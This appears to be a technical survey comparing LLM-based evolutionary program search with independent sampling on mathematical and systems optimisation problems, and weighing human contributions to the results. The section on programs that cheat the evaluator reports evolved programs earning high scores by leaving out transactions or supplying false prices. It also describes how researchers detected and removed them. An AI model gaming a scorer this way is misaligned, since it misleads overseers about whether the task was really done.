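FunSearch outperformed random edits, but this doesn't show that evolution helps, because the random mutator used the same archive. Testing whether evolution helps requires a comparison with independent sampling, in which the model never sees its earlier attempts. If independent sampling does as well as evolution, the results come from the model's prior.

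Early experiments clearly favoured evolution. Several larger ones from 2026 found a much smaller advantage, and on some problems none at all.

### The first ablations

To remove evolution from FunSearch, Romera-Paredes and colleagues gave the model the same starting prompt every time. None of these runs completed the admissible set with 3,003 elements, which two of five runs had completed with evolution. Other parts of the system mattered less. One of five runs still succeeded with a single example program in each prompt, and runs with one island instead of ten found large but incomplete sets.

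Without evolution, FunSearch's sparse prompt never included a better function than the trivial starting one, which made this a hard test for independent sampling. Some of evolution's advantage may have come from indicating what a useful function looks like, which a fuller prompt could also have done.

Removing evolution also worsened AlphaEvolve's results, despite its fuller prompts. Novikov and colleagues tested this on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. The version without evolution gave the model the same initial program each time, so every proposal was one edit away from that program. The optimiser that found the 48-multiplication method was 15 successive changes away from its initial program, and a model is unlikely to make all of them at once.

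*Understanding the Importance of Evolutionary Search in Automated Heuristic Design* (2024) made a broader comparison, covering four evolutionary methods, four problems and nine language models, with five runs of each combination. It also concluded that evolutionary search was important.

### Twenty dollars per problem

The first serious challenge came from Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system designed to need few samples, with two much simpler methods. One was independent sampling. The other, sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in rounds of 20. After the first round, the model is shown three programs from the previous round with their scores, chosen at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score. After ten rounds, the method starts again from scratch.

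Each method was tested on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 per problem for Gemini 2.5 models. AlphaEvolve's own results are only a reference point, since it probably had a much larger budget and more background information.

| Problem | Better is | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
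| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
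| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles in a square | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Independent sampling, conditioned sampling and ShinkaEvolve all reached the same value on two of the nine problems. Of the other seven, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two and lost on five, while conditioned sampling beat it on four and lost on three.

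These results are stronger evidence against the mechanisms ShinkaEvolve adds to feedback than against feedback itself. Conditioned sampling has no islands and no rule for choosing good parents, but it shows the model earlier programs and their scores. It beat independent sampling on four problems, tied on three and lost on two. Seeing earlier programs seems to help somewhat, even without a rule for selecting the best ones.

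The kissing number problem is the big exception to the simple methods' success. Both found 438 spheres, far fewer than AlphaEvolve's 593. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models often try to construct the whole arrangement directly, at least in their first answer, instead of extending a known one. Iteration should therefore help, but ShinkaEvolve also iterates and found only 402. AlphaEvolve's lead could come from its budget, its background information or its evolutionary search. Its own ablation is better evidence than this comparison that iteration helps on this problem.

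The simple methods also did well outside mathematics. On ten difficult optimisation tasks, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions, conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, in six, but independent sampling did so in only two. First drafts almost never ran without errors in these competitions, so the researchers let both simple methods debug each program until it worked. Even the "independent" samples therefore needed feedback from error messages.

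Gideoni and colleagues conclude that how people set up a problem matters more than which search method they use. They also expect their results to hold at larger budgets, and cite later work by George Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs, in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each.

The main weakness of the mathematical comparison is that ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so its results could reflect good or bad luck. It had only one because running all three methods cost more than 70 dollars each time.

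### One run or forty

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, measured how much the number of runs matters. They compared three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, on five tasks. Two were circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points in a triangle placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three came from computer systems:

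- **PRISM** schedules language models on servers.
- **Cloudcast** plans how to send data to many destinations cheaply.
- **Transaction scheduling** puts transactions in an order that finishes them quickly.

Each system had 40 separate runs on each task, with 200 proposals per run, all using gpt-5-mini. On Cloudcast, EvoX ranked last by the expected score of a single run and first by the best score of 40 runs. The ranking of the systems also changed between one run and 40 on most of the other tasks.

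This happens because the best of many runs depends on rare successes. Suppose one system always scores 10, while another scores 20 in a tenth of its runs and 5 in the rest. The first has the higher average, 10 to 6.5, but over 40 runs the second has a 98.5 percent chance of scoring 20 at least once. ShinkaEvolve's losses to the simple methods might also have shrunk or disappeared with more runs, though a fair comparison would give the simple methods more runs too.

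The number of runs also determines how much evolution takes place. With a budget of 8,000 proposals, one could make 8,000 runs of one proposal each, which is close to independent sampling, or one run in which every proposal can build on earlier ones. The best split depended on both the system and the task. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22.

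### Counting tokens instead of programs

All the comparisons so far raise the question of what counts as an equal budget. FunSearch's ablation gave both sides the same number of programs. But in newer systems, an evolved program takes much more text to produce than an independent sample. The prompt for an evolutionary step contains the current program and others from the archive, and both tend to grow during a run, while an independent sample needs only the task description.

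*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, uses the logs of their 600 runs to count tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. One evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, depending on the system and the task, and an independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. On average, one proposal used as many tokens as 5.7 samples.

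The researchers then drew 8,000 independent samples for each task and compared the best scores at equal cost. The table gives the range of evolution's advantage across the three systems, after the researchers removed programs that cheated.

| Task | Samples for the price of one proposal | Advantage at equal proposals | Advantage at equal tokens | Gain from the last doubling of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
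| Heilbronn | 6.0 | 31 to 33% | 23 to 28% | 1.37% |
| Cloudcast | 5.8 | 2 to 6% | −1 to 5% | 3.63% |
| Circle packing | 4.6 | 2 to 4% | 1 to 4% | 0.00% |
| Transaction scheduling | 7.2 | 3 to 4% | 2 to 4% | 0.44% |
| PRISM | 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0.38% |

With the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage over repeated sampling was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 system-task pairings. The three larger advantages were all on the Heilbronn problem.

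Oved and colleagues argue that evolution's reported advantage is often an artifact of counting proposals. Their results support a weaker conclusion, that the advantage was small on most of these tasks whether one counts proposals or tokens. Switching from proposals to tokens lowered the average advantage only from 9 to 7 percent, and 11 of the 15 pairings were already at 5 percent or less before the switch. Getting 5.7 times as many samples amounts to about two and a half doublings, and a doubling achieved little by then, as the last column shows.

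An average advantage of a few percent can still decide whether a search breaks a record, though it may not be worth the trouble if the aim is a good server schedule. AlphaEvolve raised the total of the radii in circle packing from 2.634 to 2.63586, or by 0.07 percent. EvoX's advantage over independent sampling on the same problem is 4 percent, more than 50 times as large. The best of EvoX's 40 full runs scored 2.6360, at the level of the record, and a packing 4 percent worse would have been well below what people had already found.

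The researchers also describe their margins as lower bounds. They could compare the methods only up to the number of tokens that the 8,000 samples had used, between 28 and 48 million depending on the task. That is only about a fifth of the tokens that the evolutionary runs used on each task. At the cut-off, independent sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still making progress, so a larger budget would probably have increased evolution's advantage.

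The advantage also depends on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution's advantage was again small on circle packing, at 1 to 7 percent, but it was 17 to 26 percent on Heilbronn. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the advantage on the three systems tasks ranged from 6 to 59 percent and averaged 30 percent. It was more than 50 percent on Cloudcast, where evolution had hardly helped gpt-5-mini. So the finding that sampling is almost as good on most tasks does not hold for every model.

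### Programs that cheat the evaluator

On transaction scheduling, AdaEvolve's highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. This gave it a score about five times as high as the best independent sample, so evolution seemed to have a large advantage until the researchers checked the winning programs.

AdaEvolve's result is a scorer exploit, meaning that its program got a high score without doing the intended task. The score was $10^6/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the time the schedule takes to finish. EvoX's best program scheduled every transaction in 227 time units and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's program left out transactions, finished in 46 time units, and scored 21,277. The evaluator checked that a schedule did not repeat any transaction, but not that it included them all. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap to a lesser degree, leaving out about 45 transactions.

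To remove such programs, Oved and colleagues reran the leading candidates and counted the transactions each one scheduled. They went through each run in order and reran a program only if its score beat the best score that had already passed this check, so they reran about six programs per run instead of 200. They applied the same check to the independent samples. AdaEvolve's score fell from 5.06 to 1.02 times that of independent sampling, and OpenEvolve's fell from 1.14 to 1.02 times. EvoX's stayed at 1.04 times because all its winning programs had scheduled every transaction.

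Other tasks had similar problems. One Cloudcast program supplied false prices for the network connections it used, which made its plan look cheaper. In PRISM, a program could score well while serving only 2 percent of requests, but the researchers already had a check that excluded such programs. The evaluators for circle packing and Heilbronn verify the finished arrangement, and the researchers found no exploits in either task.

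Exploits can distort a comparison in evolution's favour because evolution builds on the highest-scoring programs. In the worst transaction-scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit. Independent sampling may also produce a program that uses an exploit, but it does not build later programs from it.

Random variation in the scores causes a milder version of the problem. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design scaffolds, programs that combine several calls to a language model, for answering questions from a mathematics competition. Every method's chosen scaffold scored more than 10 percentage points lower on new questions than in the search, because it had been chosen partly for a lucky score. Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer did better than these scaffolds. When they repeated the tests more often, they found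 no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling.

### Keeping only the best program

Evolution combines feedback, which lets the model build on earlier programs, with a system for storing many programs, keeping them varied and choosing among them. These comparisons don't fully separate the two. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) kept the feedback and removed almost all of that system.

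Hill Sampling stores only the current program. It samples many separate edits to that program from a model, usually 64 or 512 at a time. The best edited program replaces the current one if it scores at least as high, and the process repeats.

On circle packing, Hill Sampling set a record among published methods in under five hours, using a small open model on eight GPUs. It beat the previous record only in the eighth decimal place, but it reached that level in 14 rounds of 512 edits. The winning program therefore went through at most 14 improvements, each found among 512 edits. On Erdős's minimum overlap problem, Hill Sampling slightly improved on AlphaEvolve's result in 70 rounds.

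Independent sampling, which here meant making separate edits to the original program, did worse than Hill Sampling on circle packing. On the Erdős problem, its average was high, but none of its runs matched Hill Sampling's best. The researchers gave each method the same number of model responses. Both methods put one program in the prompt, so the difference in cost per response was probably much smaller than in the token study.

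Beck and colleagues also tested whether it helps to train the model during the search. They used evolution strategies, a method that changes the model's weights instead of the programs. It adds random noise to the weights to make 64 slightly different copies of the model, half of them with the opposite noise to the other half. Each copy writes programs, and the method then moves the original weights towards the noise that led to higher scores:

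$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{32}R_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\epsilon_i$ for one of the noise patterns, $R_i$ for how much better the model did with that noise than with its opposite, and $\eta$ for the step size.

On circle packing, this training raised the average score but made the best program worse. Setting $\eta$ to zero, which removed the learning and left only random noise in the weights, produced better discoveries. Independent sampling with no noise in the weights did better still. The likely reason is that the training favours a high average score, whereas a discovery needs only one exceptional program. Combining Hill Sampling with training gave no significant improvement on the Erdős problem.

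This is evidence against only one training method. TTT-Discover, which updates the weights of a much larger model during its search, has a better result on the Erdős problem than Hill Sampling. The improvement could come from the training, the larger model, or both.

Finally, the researchers restored some of the missing components. On the Erdős problem, they let the model edit several good programs instead of one, added random or unusual programs, kept separate populations, and showed the model the output of its code. None of these additions helped significantly, and most made the results worse.

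### No search method is best everywhere

Results on a single problem can't establish that simple methods are always better. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this question in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They compared 30 search methods on all 12 combinations of three mathematical problems and four language models, generating more than 3.1 million programs.

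Their baseline was almost the same as Hill Sampling, since it always edits the best program so far. They then added the components of OpenEvolve and of TTT-Discover's search one at a time. No method was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 combinations. For example, occasionally editing an older program improved both larger models' results on Heilbronn but made results worse elsewhere.

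The method with the best overall record edited the best program 80 percent of the time and a random earlier one the rest of the time. Its result was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, which raised the probability of doing so well by chance from 0.023 to 0.68. Without such a correction, one or two of 30 methods will typically pass the usual 0.05 threshold by luck. The full version of OpenEvolve had the worst overall record. Its longer prompts did not count against it, because the researchers gave each method the same number of programs, not the same number of tokens.

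Gupta and colleagues tested only methods that build on earlier programs, not independent sampling. Their experiment therefore compares the machinery of evolutionary search but doesn't show whether feedback from earlier programs helps.

They also found a practical way to choose a method when the best one isn't known in advance. A run's score at the halfway point usually predicted its final rank well, so they could start 12 runs with different methods and drop the weakest in stages until one remained. This used as many programs as five complete runs and averaged 85.8 percent, compared with 84.4 percent for five runs of the baseline and 82.5 percent for five runs of a randomly chosen method. The gain is small, but it comes from using early results to choose the search method as well as the programs.

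### When iteration pays

A simple calculation shows when building on earlier programs should be worth its cost. Suppose an independent sample reaches some target score with probability $q$ and costs 1 unit. An evolutionary search reaches the same score through $m$ successive improvements. Each proposal costs $k$ units and achieves the next improvement with probability $r$. The expected costs are $1/q$ for sampling and $km/r$ for evolution, so evolution is cheaper if

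$$q<\frac{r}{km}.$$

Suppose evolution needs ten improvements, each proposal has a 1 in 20 chance of making the next one, and a proposal takes 5.7 times as much compute as an independent sample. Evolution then uses as much compute as 1,140 samples on average, so it is the better choice if fewer than one in 1,140 independent samples would reach the target directly.

When testing is slow, the price of a model call matters little, so $k$ is close to 1. The threshold in the example becomes one in 200, so evolution is worthwhile much more often. Counting tokens is therefore reasonable for circle packing but would be misleading for an AlphaEvolve problem where each test takes hours. Token counts also matter little for FunSearch, whose prompts are short and whose tests are slow.

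The Heilbronn problem fits the description of a task with many small improvements that a single attempt rarely combines. Oved and colleagues found that evolution won clearly on it with all three systems and both models they tried. In the twenty-dollar comparison, conditioned sampling also beat independent sampling on Heilbronn by 9 percent and matched AlphaEvolve's result.

A test from mobile networks shows the same pattern. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) compared evolution with prompting alone for writing programs that divide a network's capacity among different services. Each method had ten runs of 64 proposals. Prompting alone gained little after the first few attempts, while all three versions of evolution kept improving. Matching the methods by number of proposals favours evolution, but extra samples would probably not have helped prompting alone much, since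 its results had levelled off.

Independent sampling does best when a single program can do most of the searching itself. In circle packing, a model can write a program that tries many random arrangements and improves each with a standard optimiser. Hill Sampling's record came from such a program, with 128 starting points. FunSearch's priority functions could not search this way, because the skeleton used each one to build a single set. This may partly explain why removing evolution worsened results so much more in FunSearch than in most of the 2026 experiments.

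Iteration can also hold a search back if the starting program is unsuitable. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, Beck and colleagues found that Hill Sampling, independent edits and training all reached the same best score, 1.1095. ShinkaEvolve had also stopped at that score, while independent sampling from scratch had reached 1.1237. Hill Sampling's starting program searched for sets of integers below 250, but the best known sets are sparse and may contain numbers in the millions. After the researchers removed the starting program, described the known solutions in the prompt, and used a different model with more time to run its code, Hill Sampling reached 99 percent of AlphaEvolve's score.

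## How much of the insight do people supply?

Hill Sampling got stuck on a problem about sums and differences of sets, and people had to intervene because a search can't rewrite its own prompt or change its starting point. People also choose the problem, write the evaluator and interpret the results. Most comparisons between search methods keep these choices fixed, so they can't show how much the outcome depends on them.

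### Taking the skeleton away

FunSearch's designers tested the skeleton on I(15,10), the admissible set with 3,003 elements. In the version without a skeleton, the model had to write a program that returned all the candidate vectors as an ordered list, instead of writing a priority function. None of that version's five runs completed the set, while two of five did with the skeleton. Romera-Paredes and colleagues conclude that the skeleton and evolution were particularly critical.

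The two tasks are more similar than they seem, because a program could calculate a priority for each candidate and then sort the list. The model could therefore have rebuilt the missing structure in a few lines, but either it seldom did so or doing so wasn't enough.

The experiment probably understates what people contributed, because the "without skeleton" version still included human code. People wrote the greedy procedure that builds the set from the list. They also limited the search to sets with a certain symmetry, which they had learned about from one of FunSearch's own programs.

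### A symmetry in an evolved program

FunSearch had found a complete set I(12,7), which has 792 elements with 12 coordinates each. Its designers, who included the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, wanted to know how the program worked. To make it easier to read, they evolved it further with a slightly different score,

$$s=|A|-10^{-6}\,b,$$

where $|A|$ is the size of the set and $b$ is the number of vectors outside the set that have a higher priority than some member of it. The tiny penalty favours functions that describe the set closely over functions that rely on the skeleton to reject bad candidates.

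The new program was longer, but its pattern was easier to see. It treated the 12 coordinates as four groups of three, and rotating the entries within a group did not change a vector's priority. The researchers checked the finished set and found the same symmetry, which was not guaranteed because the skeleton rejects some candidates along the way.

They then guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. A complete I(15,10) normally requires 30,030 choices between 1 and 2. The symmetric version requires 455 choices between two options, because it needs only one pattern for each of the 101 ways to divide the ten nonzero coordinates among five groups of three.

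FunSearch raised the lower bound on the cap set capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2184 before anyone used the symmetry. People then changed the skeleton to search only for sets with that symmetry, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total gain therefore came after their change. They deserve only part of the credit for that later gain, because the evolved program already contained the symmetry when they noticed it. They contributed the guess that a pattern in one set would hold for others.

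### Hints in the prompt

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing 26 circles into a square gives the best known total of the radii, suggests putting larger circles near the centre, and recommends particular optimisation routines. Gideoni and colleagues compared this prompt with a minimal one that described the task and included code for checking a packing, but gave no advice on how to find a good one. ShinkaEvolve reached its best published result in all three runs with the standard prompt and in one of three with the minimal prompt.

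Six runs are too few to establish the size of the effect. If the prompt made no difference, all three expert-prompt runs would still be among the four successes one time in five.

The same advice made the simple methods worse. The total fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling and from 2.636 to 2.621 for conditioned sampling. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt was written to correct mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make but other methods may not.

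A different hint did help independent sampling. In an earlier version of their work, the researchers included a function that calculates the best radii for any given set of centres. With 1,000 samples, independent sampling then matched ShinkaEvolve's best total. The problem has 78 unknown numbers, and the function solves for 26 of them, the radii, which leaves only the 52 coordinates of the centres to search for.

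Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner gained much broader experience with hints when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. They report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. They learned this from practice, not from a controlled experiment, but they did run the system both with and without a hint on some problems.

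One such problem concerns Nikodym sets in a plane with $q^2$ points, where $q$ is the square of a prime. For every point in the plane, a Nikodym set must contain all the other points on some line through that point. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out on the order of $q\log q$ points. The researchers then told it that leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible, but not how. It immediately found sets that left out a constant fraction of $q^{3/2}$ points, and eventually sets that left out $q^{3/2}$, apart from smaller terms. For $q=101^2$, $q^{3/2}$ is about 1,030,000, while $q\log q$ is about 94,000.

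The hint helped a surprising amount, given that it contained no method. It may have led the model to a construction in its training data, or kept the model from refining an approach that could never get that far.

On another problem, AlphaEvolve also needed people to supply the method. A difference basis is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to $n$. For example, {0, 1, 4, 6} works for $n=6$. The score is the square of the set's size divided by $n$, here $16/6\approx 2.67$, and lower is better. AlphaEvolve could not beat the record of 2.6571 without expert advice. After the researchers gave it code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction, it reached 2.6390.

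Hints seem to matter less if the model recognises the problem. The Hausdorff–Young inequality is well known, and AlphaEvolve guessed within two iterations that a bell curve was the best function, however much context it had. The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is also solved, but the researchers posed it in terms of overlapping intervals, and the models did not seem to connect this version with the literature. When asked for a general pattern, AlphaEvolve quickly reached 1.5, then stopped improving. Hints based on a published example raised this to about 1.533, still short of the true value of about 1.5675.

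AlphaEvolve also found a useful method by itself on one of the autocorrelation problems, which asks how close a certain ratio can get to 1. A quick run reached 0.8962. Two other researchers then reached 0.9016 using gradients, which show how to adjust each number to improve the score. After seeing their result, Georgiev and colleagues let their own experiment run longer. Within a few hours AlphaEvolve discovered that gradients worked well, and it eventually reached 0.961. The main thing people contributed here was learning that the search had stopped too early.

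### Choosing what to search

The uncertainty inequality shows how much the formulation can matter. Let $f$ be a symmetric function that is not positive at zero, and let $A(f)$ be the distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. The Fourier transform $\hat f$ describes the same function as a mixture of waves, and it must meet the same condition at zero. The inequality states that

$$A(f)\,A(\hat f)\ge C$$

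for some constant $C$. Any suitable $f$ gives an upper bound on $C$, so the task is to find one for which the product is small.

A computer can't search through all functions, so people choose a family with a few adjustable numbers. AlphaEvolve used a family from earlier mathematical work. Each function in it is a bell curve multiplied by a combination of four standard polynomials, called Hermite polynomials. Within this family, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

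Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled the polynomials to avoid numerical errors. ShinkaEvolve and the simple methods all reached 0.3482, still for $20 each. Changing the family of polynomials improved the bound about 20 times as much as searching the old family had.

Even so, 0.3482 was not a record, because mathematicians had already found better families.

| Family of functions | Bound before program search | Bound after program search |
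|---|---|---|
| Hermite polynomials, four terms | 0.3523 | 0.3521 |
| Hermite polynomials, eight terms | – | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre polynomials, chosen by their double roots | 0.3283 | 0.3216 |
| Unpublished approach of Cohn, de Laat and Gonçalves | 0.3102 | – |

AlphaEvolve produced the 0.3216 in the third row, an improvement of 0.0067, so a search can gain a lot within a good family. But with six double roots it only matched the earlier bound, and it needed a larger family, with twelve, to reach 0.3216. The function behind the bound of 0.3102 appears to have a different structure, and Georgiev and colleagues think finding it might require a different set-up.

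Gideoni and colleagues also deliberately made some search spaces smaller. When they capped each circle's radius at 0.1, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached a total of 2.514, well below the usual 2.636. The cap was bound to lower the best possible score, but the identical totals suggest that the formulation, rather than the search, limited the result. This isn't true of every problem. On the kissing number problem, for instance, all three methods stopped far below the known solution.

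### Designing the score

Someone has to work out how the evaluator can reward partial progress. For the kissing number problem, Georgiev and colleagues fixed the number of spheres and added up how much they overlapped, instead of using the obvious score, the number of spheres that fit. If the centres of two spheres of radius 1 are a distance $d<2$ apart, the penalty is $2-d$. An arrangement of 593 spheres with a small total overlap then scores better than one with a large overlap, although neither is valid. When the total is close enough to zero, a mathematical argument can turn the arrangement into an exact solution.

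The researchers learned how to design evaluators partly from their mistakes. In their first problem, they asked AlphaEvolve for a single function and had the evaluator test thousands of simple variations on it. This forced their own search method on the system, and the results were poor. They also let it propose any function, and it kept finding highly irregular ones that got impossible scores by exploiting errors in the numerical integration. They now say they would use only step functions and let AlphaEvolve write the search method, as they did successfully on similar problems. These changes would have prevented the impossible scores and made better use of the model.

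### The elliptic curve records

The recent search for elliptic curves of high rank also depended on people choosing where to look, although it sifted through curves instead of evolving programs. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form $y^2=x^3+ax+b$. Its rank is, roughly, the number of independent starting points needed to generate all the solutions in which $x$ and $y$ are fractions. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and raised the record to 29 with Zev Klagsbrun in 2024.

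In August 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank at least 30 and 31, which they had found with an internal version of the company's model Claude. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that they used a relatively simple prompt, though both know the field well. By November, AI-assisted searches had covered roughly $10^{19}$ curves and found three of rank at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch *Transformation*.

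All of the new curves come from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which slices a special surface into elliptic curves. The Simons Collaboration's *Record breaking elliptic curve!* (2024) explains how this led to the record of 29 independent points. The slices generally have 17, and Elkies and Klagsbrun looked for slices with more. On the record curve they found another 12. The choice of surface had therefore supplied 17 of the 29 points before the search began.

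A simple prompt is thus weak evidence that people contributed little, since Elkies's technique was already in the literature. The mathematician Andrej Dujella told Quanta Magazine that AI is "now a real participant in the search" but that a person had built the surface two decades earlier. For years that surface was the only useful one. Since August, Samuel Li, a microchip engineer and amateur number theorist involved in the AI search, has found several others.

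### Koza's AI ratio

Long before FunSearch, John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming, proposed a way to compare what people and machines contribute. His "AI ratio" (artificial-to-intelligence ratio) divides what an automated method delivers by the intelligence a person supplies when applying it to a particular problem, so a high ratio means the method delivers a lot with little human thought. In *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming*, Koza (2010) counted at least 76 results that could compete with human work, in fields such as antennas and quantum circuits.

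The ratio has no agreed unit, so its value depends on what one counts. For the complete I(15,10), the human-written skeleton produces 1,842 of the 3,003 elements with the trivial priority function, and the evolved function adds the other 1,161, for a ratio of 0.63. In lines of code, the ratio is only about 0.1 to 0.2, because the skeleton has about 90 lines written by people and FunSearch's functions usually have 10 to 20.

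Neither number measures insight well. Counting elements treats the last ones as no harder to find than the first, although random edits never got within 240 elements of a complete set. Counting lines gives almost no weight to the symmetry, which takes a sentence to describe but removed more than 98 percent of the choices.

Koza's definition also excludes the human knowledge in a model's training data, because nobody supplies it for a particular problem. The machine therefore gets the credit for techniques it learned from people. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the system, who wants to know how much more work they will have to do, but it is less useful for deciding where the insight came from.

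Working time is perhaps the most practical measure of what people contribute. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours at most to prepare a problem for AlphaEvolve, which suggests a high ratio of results to human effort. But the team included Terence Tao, who drew on decades of mathematical experience in those hours.

### Can models do this work too?

Current models seem quite capable of making some of these human contributions. Adding terms to a polynomial and rescaling it is routine numerical work, and a model that can write a search algorithm can also write an evaluator. People usually design the formulation, but this may reflect how they built these systems more than what models can do. Gideoni and colleagues think letting the search change its own set-up is a promising direction.

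Georgiev and colleagues had already given parts of the work to AI systems. A literature search tool based on Google's Gemini model suggested the difference basis problem, but people had to supply the construction that led to the new record. Models also helped interpret results. AlphaEvolve found new examples of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in a three-dimensional space with finitely many points. Deep Think, a Gemini system for long reasoning, found a formula for the size of one of these sets and proved it. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, turned the proof into a form a computer could check.

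People took over again on harder cases. The proofs in four dimensions were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The mathematicians simplified the surfaces, added a probabilistic argument, and obtained a better result than AlphaEvolve's.

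Newer systems can work without much of this preparation. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results by OpenAI's internal Astra model that resolved or advanced long-standing problems. One concerns the existence of non-sofic groups, which are infinite groups that finite permutations cannot approximate. Someone who asks a model for a proof doesn't have to write a skeleton or devise a graded score. People still posed the questions, so these results are better evidence that models can find their own approach than that they can choose problems.

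A more direct test would give a model only an informal description of a problem and let it choose the search space and the score. An expert would prepare the same problem separately, and both versions would run with the same search method and budget. The uncertainty inequality would suit this test because any valid function gives a bound on $C$, however the search found it. The model could then change everything about the search while people kept control of the final check.

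## What the evolved programs contain

Researchers can't tell from a higher score what changed in a program. The new version may contain a new algorithm, the old algorithm with better constants, or a known method that the model learned in training. It may also just fit the evaluator's test cases more closely. The difference matters because a conventional optimiser can tune constants, and a model that recalls a known method hasn't discovered one. To tell these cases apart, researchers have examined the parts of individual programs, labelled thousands of edits and tried to remove knowledge from models.

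### One program, line by line

FunSearch also evolved rules for online bin packing, in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and each must go immediately into a bin of fixed capacity. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. A standard rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. In one version of the problem, bins hold 150 units and item sizes are whole numbers from 20 to 100.

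FunSearch's program for this version is a list of ten conditions on the space an item would leave in a bin. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, worked out what the list does. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, the program picks one of the tightest fits. Otherwise it picks a bin that would have more than 21 units left, which can be a new bin. Half of the conditions never affect a decision.

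The rule works because no item is smaller than 20. If a bin has 70 units left and an item of size 55 arrives, best fit might use that bin and leave a gap of 15, which no later item can fill. FunSearch's program puts the item elsewhere and keeps the bin for a better match, such as an item of size 68.

The evolved program used about 2 percent fewer bins than best fit. Herrmann and Pallez then wrote a rule with only two thresholds, 5 and 24, which used another 0.7 percent fewer. Choosing the thresholds took minutes on a laptop. The evolved program therefore contained one good structural idea, unnecessary code, and constants that a simple search could improve.

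Herrmann and Pallez deny that this is a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier work on these item sizes, and they suspect that nobody had thought the question important. FunSearch's program for another distribution of sizes was so opaque that they had to run experiments to find out what it did. But they reached their simpler rule by studying FunSearch's programs, and they acknowledge that knowing something better than best fit existed probably helped.

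How well the idea works also depends on the sizes of the items. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) tested bin-packing rules on many other distributions and found that most rules evolved with language models did not generalise, although one of FunSearch's ranked second on independent test sets. By contrast, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that people and other AI tools could interpret and generalise many of AlphaEvolve's constructions.

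### Nine types of edit

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied the question on a much larger scale. They collected 121 runs of 100 iterations each, using four evolutionary systems and five models. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical, such as circle packing, and ten came from programming contests that score programs on how good their solutions are. A language model then labelled each of about 10,000 edits with one or more of nine types.

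| Type of edit | What it does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers, such as a step size |
| Local refinement | Adjusts an existing routine |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component and keeps the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Gets the same output with less computation |
| Bug fix | Corrects an error |
| Pruning | Removes a component |
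| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing what it does |
| External dependency | Adds or removes an outside library |

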